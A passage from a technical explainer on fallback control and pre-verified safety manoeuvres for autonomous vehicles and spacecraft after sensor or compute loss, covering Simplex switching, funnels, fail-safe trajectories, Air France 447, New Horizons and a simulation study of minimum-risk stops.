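The separate computer prevents the collision by cutting the stopping distance by 9 m, with no improvement in detection. The margin is only 1.9 m, however, and the position error could use up 1 m of it. Detection will also sometimes take longer than the 1.4 s average.

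An instant switch can also jolt the vehicle if the two controllers' commands differ. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists such sudden transitions as a key problem of the architecture and proposes blending the commands:

u = W₁u₁ + W₂u₂

Here u₁ is the main controller's command and u₂ is the fallback's. An ordinary Simplex switch changes their weights from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 in a single step. Blending can change them gradually, but this uses some of the time available before the deadline. A blend can also be worse than either command. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it.

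### Planning an escape before the fault

A car 60 m from the obstacle has more than a second to respond. At 38 m, it couldn't brake in time even with instant detection. If steering couldn't help either, the car would be in what Zheng and colleagues call the inevitable failure set, the states from which no command can prevent a failure. A reactive method, which responds after the fault has appeared, can't prevent the failure if it detects the fault once the car is in this set.

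A proactive planner tries to keep the car out of the set by building a tree of possible futures in every cycle. One branch might assume that all sensors keep working, and another that they fail within the next second. All branches must use the same commands until the car can tell which future it is in. Each branch then has its own commands and must stay safe. To keep the car safe beyond the end of the plan, the designer can require every branch to end in a state from which a reactive fallback can take over. The car carries out only the first shared command, then plans again with new measurements.

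With everything working, the example car can wait until it is 34.3 m from the stationary lorry before braking. If it must also survive a sudden loss, and detection and switching take 0.6 s, it has to start braking at 50.6 m (9 m for the handover and 41.6 m to stop). Braking about 16 m earlier is a modest sacrifice. Protecting the car against obstacles it hasn't seen would restrict it much more, because its sight could drop to 25 m at any moment and it would always have to drive at a speed that suits that distance, even on clear days. Designers therefore have to decide which faults are likely enough to plan for.

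Zheng and colleagues explain why engineers handle most sensor and hardware faults reactively. When a component fails abruptly, the priority is to stabilise or stop the vehicle, and a fast, precomputed response suits that. Proactive planning is more common for dealing with other road users, whose intentions become clear gradually. It also needs far more computing power during driving. Recent planners finish in tens of milliseconds, but they keep the planning tree small by removing branches and may remove one that turns out to matter.

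Compute degradation would badly slow a proactive planner, but the fallback can still use a branch calculated before the loss if it has a copy. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that uses a similar idea to cover a slow decision. When a quick test flags an unusual scene, the planner keeps fallback paths available while a large language model chooses a response. The review recommends combining a proactive planner for general guidance with a fast reactive filter beneath it. This makes sense for sensor loss, since the planner can preserve enough distance for the filter to work, and the filter can respond to events missing from the planner's tree.

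### Why the fallback needs its own equipment

In the basic Simplex design, both controllers receive the same sensor data. The drone controller in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) works this way. Sharing data is acceptable if the fault is a bug in the main controller, the only kind of fault the original design covered. But if a camera freezes, the monitor and both controllers all use the same outdated data, so the monitor doesn't trigger a switch, and switching wouldn't help.

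Even rare shared faults can make a double failure much more likely. Suppose the main controller and the fallback each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, a double failure will happen about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. Improving either controller's software would barely change that rate.

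The fallback's sensors can be much simpler than the main controller's. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors to halt a car after a power failure has removed all external positioning. Fog doesn't affect these sensors, but they can't detect obstacles, and their errors accumulate. If the example car's heading is wrong by 1°, it will drift 0.7 m sideways over its 41.6 m stopping distance. The car has only 0.8 m to spare on each side of its lane, so the method works for a short stop but not for continuing the trip.

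The fallback also needs a processor and a power supply that a fault in the main system can't disable, as well as working brakes and steering. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, has redundant braking and steering. Redundancy adds cost and weight, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the logic for switching between duplicate systems can fail. They think researchers working on safety algorithms give this problem too little attention.

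### Air France Flight 447

Sometimes the fallback is a person, who has to understand the situation before acting. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the sequence of events after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

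The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 ft on autopilot while the captain was out of the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the resulting inconsistent speed readings first among the causes. This was a common-mode failure because the same ice corrupted both the left-hand and the standby airspeed displays.

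| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again, after 29 s of wrong values. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilots set maximum thrust, and the one flying keeps raising the nose. |
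| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The automation detected the bad readings and rejected them, as its designers intended, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It disconnected the autopilot and switched to "alternate law", a control mode with fewer automatic protections.

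The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, which was to set a known pitch angle and thrust that together produce a predictable speed. Just before the readings failed, the aircraft was flying steadily with its nose about 2.5° up. The copilot raised the nose to as much as 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Neither copilot called for the procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The BEA concluded that the crew hadn't connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure.

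In runtime assurance terms, the monitor worked and a suitable fallback existed, but the fallback started only if a person recognised the situation and remembered the procedure. The automation gave the copilots control before they knew why it had disconnected. One copilot read out the fault messages on the screen, but in what the BEA calls a disorganised manner. A message naming the lost measurement and the first action to take might have helped, as might software that held pitch and thrust steady for the first half minute, though nobody can know whether either would have saved the flight.

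The stall warning was also unreliable because it stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A crew could mistake a warning silenced by failed data for a sign that the stall has ended, so a display should distinguish "no stall" from "stall status unknown".

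A single accident can't show how often crews mishandle such a handover. Better probes might also have prevented this one. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew about the icing problem and had begun modifications, but hadn't yet modified this aircraft. The accident is still a reason for caution about driving systems that rely on people as a fallback. The professional pilots at the controls had 46 s between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. A person who takes over a Level 3 car may have been looking at something else and may have only several seconds.

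### Returning to normal operation

A system that takes control back as soon as a reading improves may have to switch again almost immediately. Suppose the example car's monitor hands control to the fallback whenever the car can see less than 42 m. In patchy fog, that distance could vary between 38 m and 46 m several times a second, and the car would alternate between braking and accelerating, which engineers call chattering. Zheng and colleagues warn that chattering is likely when a fault is gradual or ambiguous, as many real sensor faults are. A common remedy is to set a higher threshold for taking control back, such as 55 m.

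The switch itself also disturbs the vehicle, and the disturbance needs time to fade. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time, or dwell time, so that the fallback can stabilise the system before the main controller returns. Let V be a number that measures how far the car is from steady motion. It shrinks as e^(−λt) under either controller, but each switch may multiply it by up to μ. Over one interval of length T between switches, V therefore changes by a factor of at most μe^(−λT). This is less than 1 only if

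T > (ln μ)/λ

If a switch can triple the disturbance, which then decays at a rate λ of 0.5 per second, the time T between switches must be at least 2.2 s. Switching more often could make the disturbance grow with every switch, even though each controller is stable when it runs alone.

Waiting for a set time doesn't show that the fault has gone. A restarted radar may pass its built-in self-test while still pointing in the wrong direction, so the monitor should also compare it with other sensors while the car is moving. This test should allow a few failures. If a healthy sensor passes each check 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in a row, which would take 10 s. Allowing up to three failures raises that chance to 98%, while a sensor that fails half its checks would still have almost no chance of passing. The monitor can test the main controller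 in a similar way, by having it calculate commands without acting on them and checking whether they would have been safe.

The system can also restore its abilities one at a time. If the radar recovers but the cameras don't, the car can raise its speed limit to suit the extra range while still avoiding manoeuvres that need cameras. The software can reasonably restore abilities without human approval when the cause of the loss is known and temporary, such as fog that has lifted. After an unexplained computer restart, people should look at the data, with the car stopped, before the main controller returns, because self-tests find only the faults that their designers thought of.

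### New Horizons

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft went through such a supervised return in July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto. Its main computer was compressing images while storing the commands for the flyby, and the two tasks "were more than the processor could handle at one time", according to the project manager, Glen Fountain (quoted in Tobin, 2015, *Mission to Pluto hits a speed bump, but resumes its stride*).

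The onboard software switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work, points its antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. The first times in the table below come from NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*, and the later ones from *How NASA’s Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost* in Nautilus, by Alan Stern, the mission's leader, and David Grinspoon.

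| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 1:54 p.m. | Controllers lose contact |
| 4 July, 3:15 p.m. | Controllers receive a signal from the backup computer |
| 4 July, 4 p.m. | A review board meets to plan the recovery |
| 5 July, about 3:15 a.m. | The team sends the first recovery commands |
| 5 July, midday | The spacecraft's reply confirms normal communications |
| 6 July | The team confirms that the main computer is running the spacecraft again |
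| 7 July | The team finishes restoring the flyby files, four hours before the sequence has to start |

Signals from the spacecraft took 4.5 hours to reach Earth, so no human could have handled the switch to the backup computer. The backup had already been transmitting for about three hours when controllers first noticed the silence. Humans controlled the entire return to the main computer. Engineers tested each step on a simulator, and review boards approved it before the team sent the commands. The team restored fast communications first, because the hundredfold increase in data rate made it possible to finish the other steps in time. It then restarted the spacecraft on the main computer, which nobody had tried in flight, and finally restored the files that the earlier restart had erased.

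Because of its caution, the New Horizons team gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, though none of the 30 was essential to the mission's main goals, according to *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015). NASA found no hardware or software fault and traced the overload to a timing flaw in the command sequence, so the team could avoid repeating that combination of tasks.

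For the flyby itself, the engineers had chosen the opposite policy, an "encounter mode" in which the spacecraft couldn't enter safe mode. After a fault, its computer would restart and resume the schedule by itself in about seven minutes. The team had planned each critical observation more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single restart couldn't ruin every attempt. A message to Earth and back took nine hours, so a spacecraft waiting for permission at closest approach would have missed the observations it had travelled nine years to make.

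## How an action pattern is verified in advance

New Horizons could resume its flyby minutes after a restart because its engineers had worked out the commands long before. A car's fallback controller needs similar preparation because it may have about a second to act, using a slowed computer. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), an algorithm took 64 s to prove that a car would follow one planned path safely despite disturbances and measurement errors. Engineers therefore have to finish such proofs before the car sets out.

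### The parts of a pattern and its conditions

A pre-verified pattern has four parts: a set of allowed start states, a control rule that produces the commands, a region the machine may sweep through while the rule runs, and an end state. The proof shows that a machine starting anywhere in the start set stays inside the region and reaches the end state. It usually can't show that the region is free of obstacles, so the system has to check that at run time.

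A pattern must end in a state that the system can hold indefinitely or from which another pattern can start. Otherwise, it only postpones the danger. Zheng and colleagues define the states a system can hold through a control-invariant set, in which every state has at least one permitted command that keeps the system in the set. Each mode has its own set. A drone with working position sensors can hover in one place, but without them it drifts, so it can no longer hold a hover. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, but it can circle. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, mention earlier work on drones in which the emergency manoeuvre was a "loiter circle".

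The proof's assumptions become the conditions for using the pattern. These are the sensors the pattern needs, the largest state-estimate error, longest latency and strongest disturbance (such as a gust or a patch of uneven road) the proof allows, and how long the pattern stays valid. The table lists them for an invented pattern, braking in lane, and compares them with the state of the illustrative car after it loses most of its sight and computing power.

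| | Braking in lane, as verified | The car after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | Up to 15 m/s, within 0.6 m of the lane's centre | 15 m/s, but its place in the lane is uncertain |
| Control rule | Brake at 4 m/s², steer towards the centre | Still available |
| Region swept | Its own lane for 32.6 m | Up to 41.6 m, and possibly part of the next lane |
| End state | Standstill with the brakes on | Still available |
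| Sensors | Wheel speed, steering angle, lane position | Lane position is poor |
| Position error | At most 0.2 m | Up to 1.0 m |
| Latency | At most 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Disturbance | At most 0.1 m sideways in 0.3 s, and enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² | Probably unchanged |
| Validity | Must start within 1 s of the last full view of the lane | Expires 1 s after the loss |

The brakes and steering work as before, but the proof no longer applies to this car. The car needs a version of the manoeuvre that engineers verified for 1.0 m of position error and 0.9 s of latency, and that version sweeps a longer and wider region. A library for degraded operation therefore has to hold several versions of the same manoeuvre, and each one adds to the verification work.

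### Why the conditions matter: a tracking error that halves

The tracking error is the distance between the machine and its planned path. Suppose the car's steering halves this error in every step of 0.3 s, while bumps and wind add up to 0.1 m. If e is the error and w the disturbance limit, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.5eₖ + w

From 0.6 m, the error is at most 0.4 m after one step, 0.3 m after two and 0.25 m after three. This limit levels off at 0.2 m, where the steering removes 0.1 m per step and the disturbance can put 0.1 m back. In general, if the steering multiplies the error by a factor a < 1 in each step and the disturbance adds at most w, the error settles at or below w/(1 − a), which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m.

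Suppose that roadworks three steps ahead narrow the lane to 2.6 m. The car is 1.9 m wide, so it has 0.35 m of room on each side, and an error of at most 0.25 m on entry is safe. If the disturbance limit doubles to 0.2 m, the error can still be 0.425 m after three steps and settles only within 0.4 m, so the car is no longer guaranteed to stay in the lane. It may well get through, because the calculation assumes that every disturbance pushes the same way. If the pushes alternated between left and right, the error would settle at about 0.13 m. A car that starts 0.6 m off its path is guaranteed to be safe only if the disturbance is at most about 0.157 m per step. A car already within 0.35 m of the path could tolerate 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 m.

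Berrueta and colleagues prove the same relation for continuous motion. If the recovery shrinks the vehicle's distance from its path at a rate γ and disturbances can increase it by at most d per second, the distance settles at or below d/γ. A tube of radius r around the path is safe only if d is at most γr. If the vehicle can't follow the planned path exactly, they add the mismatch between the path and the vehicle's real motion to d.

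The calculation so far assumes that the car knows its position exactly. If its position estimate is wrong by up to v, correcting half of the estimated error adds up to 0.5v to the actual error in each step. Even in the undamaged car, where v is 0.2 m, this has the same effect as doubling the disturbance, so the car shouldn't rely on this pattern in the roadworks. After the loss, v is 1.0 m and the error settles only within (0.1 + 0.5)/0.5 = 1.2 m, which is more than the 0.8 m of room on each side of an ordinary lane.

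Latency has a similar effect. The halving rule assumes that a correction takes full effect within one 0.3 s step. With a latency of 0.9 s, each correction responds to the error from two steps earlier, so the car keeps steering left after it has returned to the centre. With exact position data and the original disturbance of 0.1 m, the worst-case error is then about 1.3 m. One more step of delay would make the swings grow without limit. A simple remedy is to verify a gentler steering rule for use at high latency, although the car would then return to the path more slowly.

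### Libraries of manoeuvres

A vehicle can move in infinitely many ways, so searching for a safe motion is slow. In *Robust Hybrid Control for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron reduce the choice to a finite set of short motions that the vehicle can perform, and they test the idea on a simulated helicopter. A manoeuvre automaton holds these motions. *A Modular Framework for Motion Planning using Safe-by-Design Motion Primitives* (2019) describes it as a graph in which each node is a motion and each link is a permitted transition to another motion.

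Some motions are steady, such as driving straight at constant speed, and others lead from one steady motion to another. One motion can follow another only if the end of the first matches the start of the second in speed, turning rate and everything else that affects how the vehicle moves. Place and direction usually don't matter. A left turn on flat ground works the same way at every junction, so engineers can verify it once and reuse it wherever the car is. On sloping ground, the result holds only if the proof allowed for slopes.

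The 2019 framework uses a library of three motions, Hold, Forward and Backward, for a machine that moves along a line. Its planner divides the space into boxes and assigns one motion to each so that the machine avoids obstacles and reaches its goal. The planner needs only the graph, whose links already account for the equations of motion, so a slowed processor could still carry out the search.

Before any incident, engineers design the motions, prove how far the system can deviate from each one, and work out which motions can follow which. During an incident, the system finds the motions it can start from its present state, then searches the graph of permitted transitions for a sequence that ends in a state it can maintain.

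The advance proof covers every permitted start state, so its region is wider than any single run needs. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) describes how to extract, from the stored result, the smaller region for the state the car has just measured. In the example, a car begins a left turn at a measured 20.2 m/s, and extracting its region is much faster than calculating a new one. The smaller region lets the car use gaps that the full region would rule out. Sensor loss removes much of this benefit, because a car that knows its position only to within 1 m has to allow for every start state in that range.

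### Guaranteed regions around a trajectory

Majumdar and Tedrake attach a guaranteed region to each motion in the library and call it a funnel. They describe it with a function V that measures how far the machine is from the planned path, and a limit ρ that changes over time. The machine is inside the funnel at time t if

V(t, x̄) ≤ ρ(t)

where x̄ is the deviation from the path in position, speed, angle and every other part of the state. The proof has to show that, wherever V equals ρ, V is growing more slowly than ρ for every disturbance within the assumed limits. A machine at the edge of the funnel then can't cross it. The method searches for a steering rule and a funnel together, and makes the funnel as narrow as it can.

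On a desktop computer, the search took 5–10 minutes per funnel for a simple ground vehicle with four state variables, and 20–25 minutes for a quadrotor drone with twelve. One funnel can follow another if the system can shift its position so that its inlet contains the first funnel's outlet. The program checks this for every pair beforehand.

While the vehicle is moving, the software repeats these steps:

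1. It estimates the vehicle's state and collects the positions of the obstacles in sensor range.
2. It keeps the current funnel unless the planned time for it is over, the vehicle has left it, or a newly detected obstacle lies in it.
3. If it needs a new funnel, it goes through the compatible ones in order of preference and tries to shift each so that the vehicle is in the inlet and no obstacle touches the funnel.
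4. If none fits, it uses a fail-safe manoeuvre.

In simulation, the ground vehicle's software could examine all 20 funnels about 50 times a second. Choosing a path by its funnel can also give better results than choosing the one with the most clearance. In one simulated case, the path with the most clearance curved past two obstacles, but uncertainty in the vehicle's speed could have carried it into one of them. The straight path between the obstacles had less clearance but was guaranteed to be collision-free.

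Majumdar and Tedrake then tested the method on a model aeroplane weighing 76.6 g. They flew one leftward manoeuvre 30 times from different starting states, and the aircraft stayed inside the funnel every time. This is good evidence that their model of the aircraft was accurate for that manoeuvre, although the proof behind the funnel assumed no wind or modelling error. They next gave the planner 40 manoeuvres and tested it on 15 obstacle courses that it saw only after launch, and the aircraft got through 14 of them. About a third of the gaps between neighbouring obstacles were narrower than its wingspan.

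In the failed flight, the aircraft clipped a pole. The planner had picked one of the library's most aggressive manoeuvres, which required more control-surface movement than the aircraft could deliver. The proof relied on the assumption that this limit would never matter. Majumdar and Tedrake had a method for including the limit but left the limit out to save computing time, and later regretted that choice.

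### Fail-safe trajectories

A funnel accounts for the vehicle's own motion, but not for the motion of other road users. The researchers Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff are closely associated with an approach to this problem in which the vehicle always keeps a complete escape plan ready and checks it against everything other road users could physically do.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a procedure for a car that starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory in memory. In each planning step, the car looks for a new trajectory that will leave it with a fail-safe option in the next step. For each other vehicle, the software calculates a region containing every position the vehicle could reach. If the new trajectory avoids all of these regions, the car may use it. If not, the software gradually moves the planned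 acceleration towards the fail-safe one and checks again. If no trajectory passes, the car carries out the already verified fail-safe trajectory from the previous step.

The regions grow quickly. After t seconds, a vehicle that can speed up or brake at a m/s² may be anywhere in a stretch of road at² metres long. If a is 4 m/s², the stretch is 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. The example car takes 3.75 s to brake from 15 m/s, and the stretch is then 56 m. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in half the time, and the stretch would be only 14 m. A harsh fail-safe manoeuvre therefore passes the check more often and interrupts normal driving less, but is much worse for the passengers when it happens. The 2018 work used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

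In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a behaviour must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. One check confirms that the car can physically follow the plan and that the plan obeys traffic rules, and another confirms that the fail-safe trajectory doesn't overlap with any position that other road users could reach. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Pek and colleagues verified lane changes by requiring safe distances that hold without a time limit, so a car can recover if a lane change becomes unsafe halfway through. An earlier method in the same survey could reject a dangerous trajectory but offered no alternative.

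*SanDRA* (2025) applies the approach to a large language model that makes driving decisions. The software checks the candidate actions in order and takes the first one it can verify, while a parallel calculation keeps a fail-safe solution ready. Each fail-safe solution ends in an "invariably safe" state, which stays safe indefinitely. The system checks the traffic rule on safe distance against the most likely movement of the car in front, but it checks for collisions against all possible movements. This seems sensible, because a wrong guess about likely behaviour may lead the car to break the rule but does not affect the collision guarantee.

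Much of this verification happens in the seconds before an incident, rather than at the design stage or during the incident. This helps with sensor loss because a trajectory that the car verified just before its cameras failed already allows for everything the detected vehicles could do, so the car can follow it without seeing them again. The car still needs wheel speed, steering angle and some measure of its position in the lane. Its computers must also respond within the latency that the check assumed. If the check assumed 0.3 s and the computers now need 0.9 s, the example car travels 9 m beyond the end of its verified path.

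### Backup sets

Barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach danger. Let h be a measure of spare room, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the stopping distance. A typical rule is

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(xₖ)

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the spare room may shrink by at most a tenth in each control cycle. A car at 15 m/s uses up 1.5 m per cycle, so the rule starts to slow it when 15 m of spare room remains. If the main controller's command would break the rule, a small optimisation finds the nearest command that satisfies it.

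It is hard to find a function h that the vehicle can obey in every state. A careless choice allows states in which no braking or steering is strong enough. Backup sets avoid much of this problem. Engineers choose a backup controller and prove only that it can keep the vehicle within a small set of states, such as standing still in the lane. The larger safe set then consists of all states from which the backup controller reaches the small set within a fixed time without hitting anything. Engineers do not have to write down this larger set, because the software can test any state by simulating the backup controller from it.

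The proof needed beforehand is short, but the car must run the simulation in every control cycle. It must also calculate how the simulated path would shift if the starting state were slightly different, which the optimisation needs to choose a command. For a drone with 12 state variables, this means tracking 12 values for the path and 144 for its sensitivities to the starting state. A car with degraded compute would therefore also need a stored command sequence.

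Berrueta and colleagues raise two further objections. Knowing whether a state is in the set doesn't show how quickly the vehicle would return to safe motion. The optimisation also mixes the main controller's commands with the backup's, so the vehicle follows neither the intended path nor a certified one. Their method certifies the recovery tube beforehand and leaves only a distance calculation for each cycle. In their own simulated flights past uncertain obstacles, it did better than barrier functions with or without backup sets. However, it requires calculating and storing a tube for each recovery path, which backup sets don't. For sensor loss, backup sets also need an allowance for errors in the state estimate, because the simulation starts from that estimate. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) combines the two.

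### What "verified" does not cover

The proof concerns a mathematical model, and the real machine may behave differently, as with the clipped pole. Approximations inside the proof can also weaken it. Majumdar and Tedrake checked the funnel condition only at selected moments, 10 for the aeroplane and 15 for the simulated vehicles, and they acknowledge that this "does not provide an exact funnel certificate". They also replaced the true equations of motion with simpler ones that are accurate near the planned path. The 30 successful flights suggest that these approximations did little harm for the aeroplane. For a car, the most dangerous modelling error is probably a wrong value for grip. If ice reduces the available braking from 4 m/s² to 1 m/s², the braking distance from 15 m/s rises from 28.1 m to 112.5 m, and the braking pattern fails even though every calculation in its proof was correct.

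A proof also doesn't cover situations outside its conditions. In some of the aeroplane tests, the aircraft touched the operator's hand during launch and started outside most or all of the funnels, and the software switched to its fail-safe manoeuvre. Majumdar and Tedrake repeated those launches, so the 14 successes out of 15 include only flights that began more or less as planned. Real disturbances also rarely have a firm upper limit. If one control cycle in 1,000 independently brings a gust above the assumed limit, a manoeuvre lasting 40 cycles has a 4% chance of meeting at least one. Most of these gusts would do no harm, but safety would be very likely rather than guaranteed. Engineers could raise the assumed limit, but the regions would then widen until few patterns fit on a road.

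Some situations are hard to express as conditions. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while those for unfamiliar scenes or scenes with an unusual meaning rely on testing. When a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, for example, a pattern can keep the car clear of every object and still be the wrong thing to do. Similarly, the mission faults that Tsai and Hariri injected passed every local safety check.

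When a sensor fails, the system may lose its only way to confirm a condition. The example car's braking pattern requires a position error of at most 0.2 m, and without cameras the car may be unable to check whether this still holds. A cautious designer treats a condition as unmet when no working sensor can confirm it, except for a limited time after the last confirmation. Suppose the car's last view showed the hard shoulder empty for 50 m behind it. A vehicle just beyond that range, closing at 10 m/s, could arrive in 5 s. If pulling over takes 4 s, the car must begin within 1 s of that last view, and afterwards the shoulder counts as occupied.

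Applied strictly, this rule can leave a badly damaged car with no permitted pattern. Even a blind stop using wheel-speed and steering sensors is safe only if the road ahead is clear. Majumdar and Tedrake's planner assumes a fail-safe manoeuvre is available from every state the robot may reach. In their flights, the aircraft switched off its propeller and glided to a halt. This manoeuvre was not backed by a funnel, and it worked because the aircraft usually landed on a safety net before it hit anything.

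## Choosing among the patterns the remaining sensors support

The fallback controller may use only patterns whose conditions the remaining sensors can confirm, so it needs a quick way to turn a list of failed sensors into a list of permitted actions. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (January 2026), a simulation study of highway driving from Keio University, addresses this problem. The car in the study has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. Each of the 13 sensors either works or has failed, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, too many for engineers to write a rule for each.

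### From failed sensors to missing information

The researchers instead identified six items of information that a stop requires and asked which sensors can supply each one. The third column below follows from their list of sensor abilities. For example, if only the lidar and two radars can measure vehicles behind and all three have failed, the other ten sensors can be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of working and failed.

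| Information | Sensors that can supply it | Combinations in which all of them have failed | Hazard type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | 2 forward cameras | 2,048 | H2 |
| Distance and speed of vehicles behind | Lidar, 2 radars | 1,024 | H3 |
| Whether there is a usable road shoulder | Lidar, 3 cameras | 512 | H1 |
| Distance and speed of vehicles ahead | Lidar, 4 radars | 256 | H3 |
| Distance and speed of vehicles in the lane to the right | Lidar, 5 radars | 128 | H1 |
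| Distance and speed of vehicles in the lane to the left | Lidar, 5 radars | 128 | H1 |

H1 means that changing lanes is dangerous. H2 means that all steering is dangerous, including steering to stay in the lane. H3 means that the car can't safely choose its speed. Losses can combine, so a car can face H2 and H3 together. With six items that are each present or missing, there are at most 64 cases, few enough for people to review one by one.

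The counts don't measure how likely each loss is. Fog could blind both forward cameras at once and stop the system from detecting lane markings, whereas losing track of vehicles behind requires three failures across two kinds of device.

Information can also be available but inaccurate. When only one kind of sensor can measure a vehicle, the Keio software adjusts the measurement by that sensor's largest error, in the more dangerous direction. If the long-range radar alone measures a vehicle as 50 m ahead, the software treats it as 47 m away and closing 2.7 km/h faster than measured.

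Some entries depend on judgement. The researchers advise against moving to the shoulder after the right-side camera fails, even though they say the lidar and both forward cameras can recognise a shoulder. They also count a sensor as failed only when it gives no data. The illustrative car from earlier sections still receives data, but only out to 25 m, so its designers would have to add a range to each item, such as "vehicles ahead, up to 25 m".

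### The three stop types in ISO 23793-1

*Intelligent transport systems* (2024), numbered 23793-1, is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for minimal risk manoeuvres. The Keio researchers summarise its classification of stops as three types. In a straight stop, the car only brakes. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. In a road-shoulder stop, it changes lanes to get out of traffic. An early proposal on the BSI website had five types, with separate ones for stopping in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane.

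Applying the Keio rules to the three types gives this table, for a country where the shoulder is on the right:

| Missing information | Straight stop | In-lane stop | Shoulder stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | Yes | No | No |
| Road shoulder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicles to the right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicles to the left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicles ahead | Yes, braking for an assumed obstacle | Yes, braking for an assumed obstacle | No |
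| Vehicles behind | Yes, usually braking later | Yes, usually braking later | No |

If several items are missing, the car may use only the stops that every relevant row allows.

The straight stop remains available after every sensor loss because it needs the least information, but it isn't always safe. A car that brakes with its wheels straight on a bend of radius R drifts sideways by about s²/2R over a distance s, and can leave its lane. The example car needs 41.6 m to stop and has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so even from the exact centre of the lane it stays inside only if the radius is at least 41.6²/1.6 ≈ 1,080 m. On a 500 m bend it would drift about 1.7 m. With a position error of up to 1.0 m, the car can't use the ordinary in-lane stop either.

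ISO leaves much of the choice to developers. The standard sets requirements and tests only for the straight and in-lane stops. ISO registered a second part, on the shoulder stop, as a project in May 2024. The standard also does not cover detecting failures or deciding when to begin a manoeuvre, because ISO found no general agreement in the industry on how to classify the many possible triggers.

### Virtual objects and the decision rule

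Where both the lidar and the radar have failed, the Keio software assumes that something is there. It places a virtual object in each lane it can't observe:

- Ahead, a stationary obstacle stands where the last detected vehicle was, or 200 m away if there was none.
- Behind, a vehicle approaches at the speed limit from the last detected position, or from 80 m back if there was none.
- In a neighbouring lane, a vehicle drives alongside at the car's own speed, so the gap never opens.

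The software then calculates two quantities, treating real and virtual objects alike. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, and it must be at least 5 s. Time headway is the distance to the object ahead divided by the car's own speed, and it must be at least 2 s. Time headway matters when two vehicles drive close together at nearly the same speed, because the time to collision is then very long even though the gap is dangerous.

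The controller chooses among seven actions: a normal or emergency straight stop, a normal or emergency in-lane stop, waiting in lane for a gap, and a lane change to the right or left. The emergency stops are for cases with a virtual object ahead or behind. In a normal in-lane stop, the car brakes at 2 m/s² if everything is clear, brakes at 4 m/s² if the vehicle ahead is too close, and holds its speed if only the vehicle behind is too close. A lane change requires enough room ahead in the new lane and no vehicle detected behind in that lane. While waiting for a gap at reduced speed, the car may travel at most another 200 m.

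For a virtual obstacle ahead at distance D, the car keeps a tenth of the distance in reserve and brakes at

a = v²/(2 × 0.9D)

but never at less than 2 or more than 6 m/s². At 25 m/s with the obstacle 100 m away, a is 3.5 m/s². If a real vehicle behind comes within 5 s of a collision, the car stops braking and holds its speed until the time to collision recovers. It does so only while the required braking is below 4 m/s². Above that, the obstacle ahead takes priority. If the virtual object is behind, the car holds its speed for the first 5 s, unless it gets too close to a vehicle ahead, and an external display warns following drivers.

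### Three simulated highways

The researchers tested the rule in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one scenario for each direction of loss.

| Scenario | Failed sensors | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lidar and two front radars | Car at 25 m/s, vehicle last detected 100 m ahead, another 50 m behind at 27 m/s | Pauses its braking three times and stops 1.3 m short of the virtual obstacle |
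| B | Lidar and two rear radars | Car at 22 m/s, vehicle 80 m ahead at 20 m/s, undetected vehicle 50 m behind at 30 m/s | Holds its speed for 2.6 s, brakes, holds again, then brakes to a stop from 5 s |
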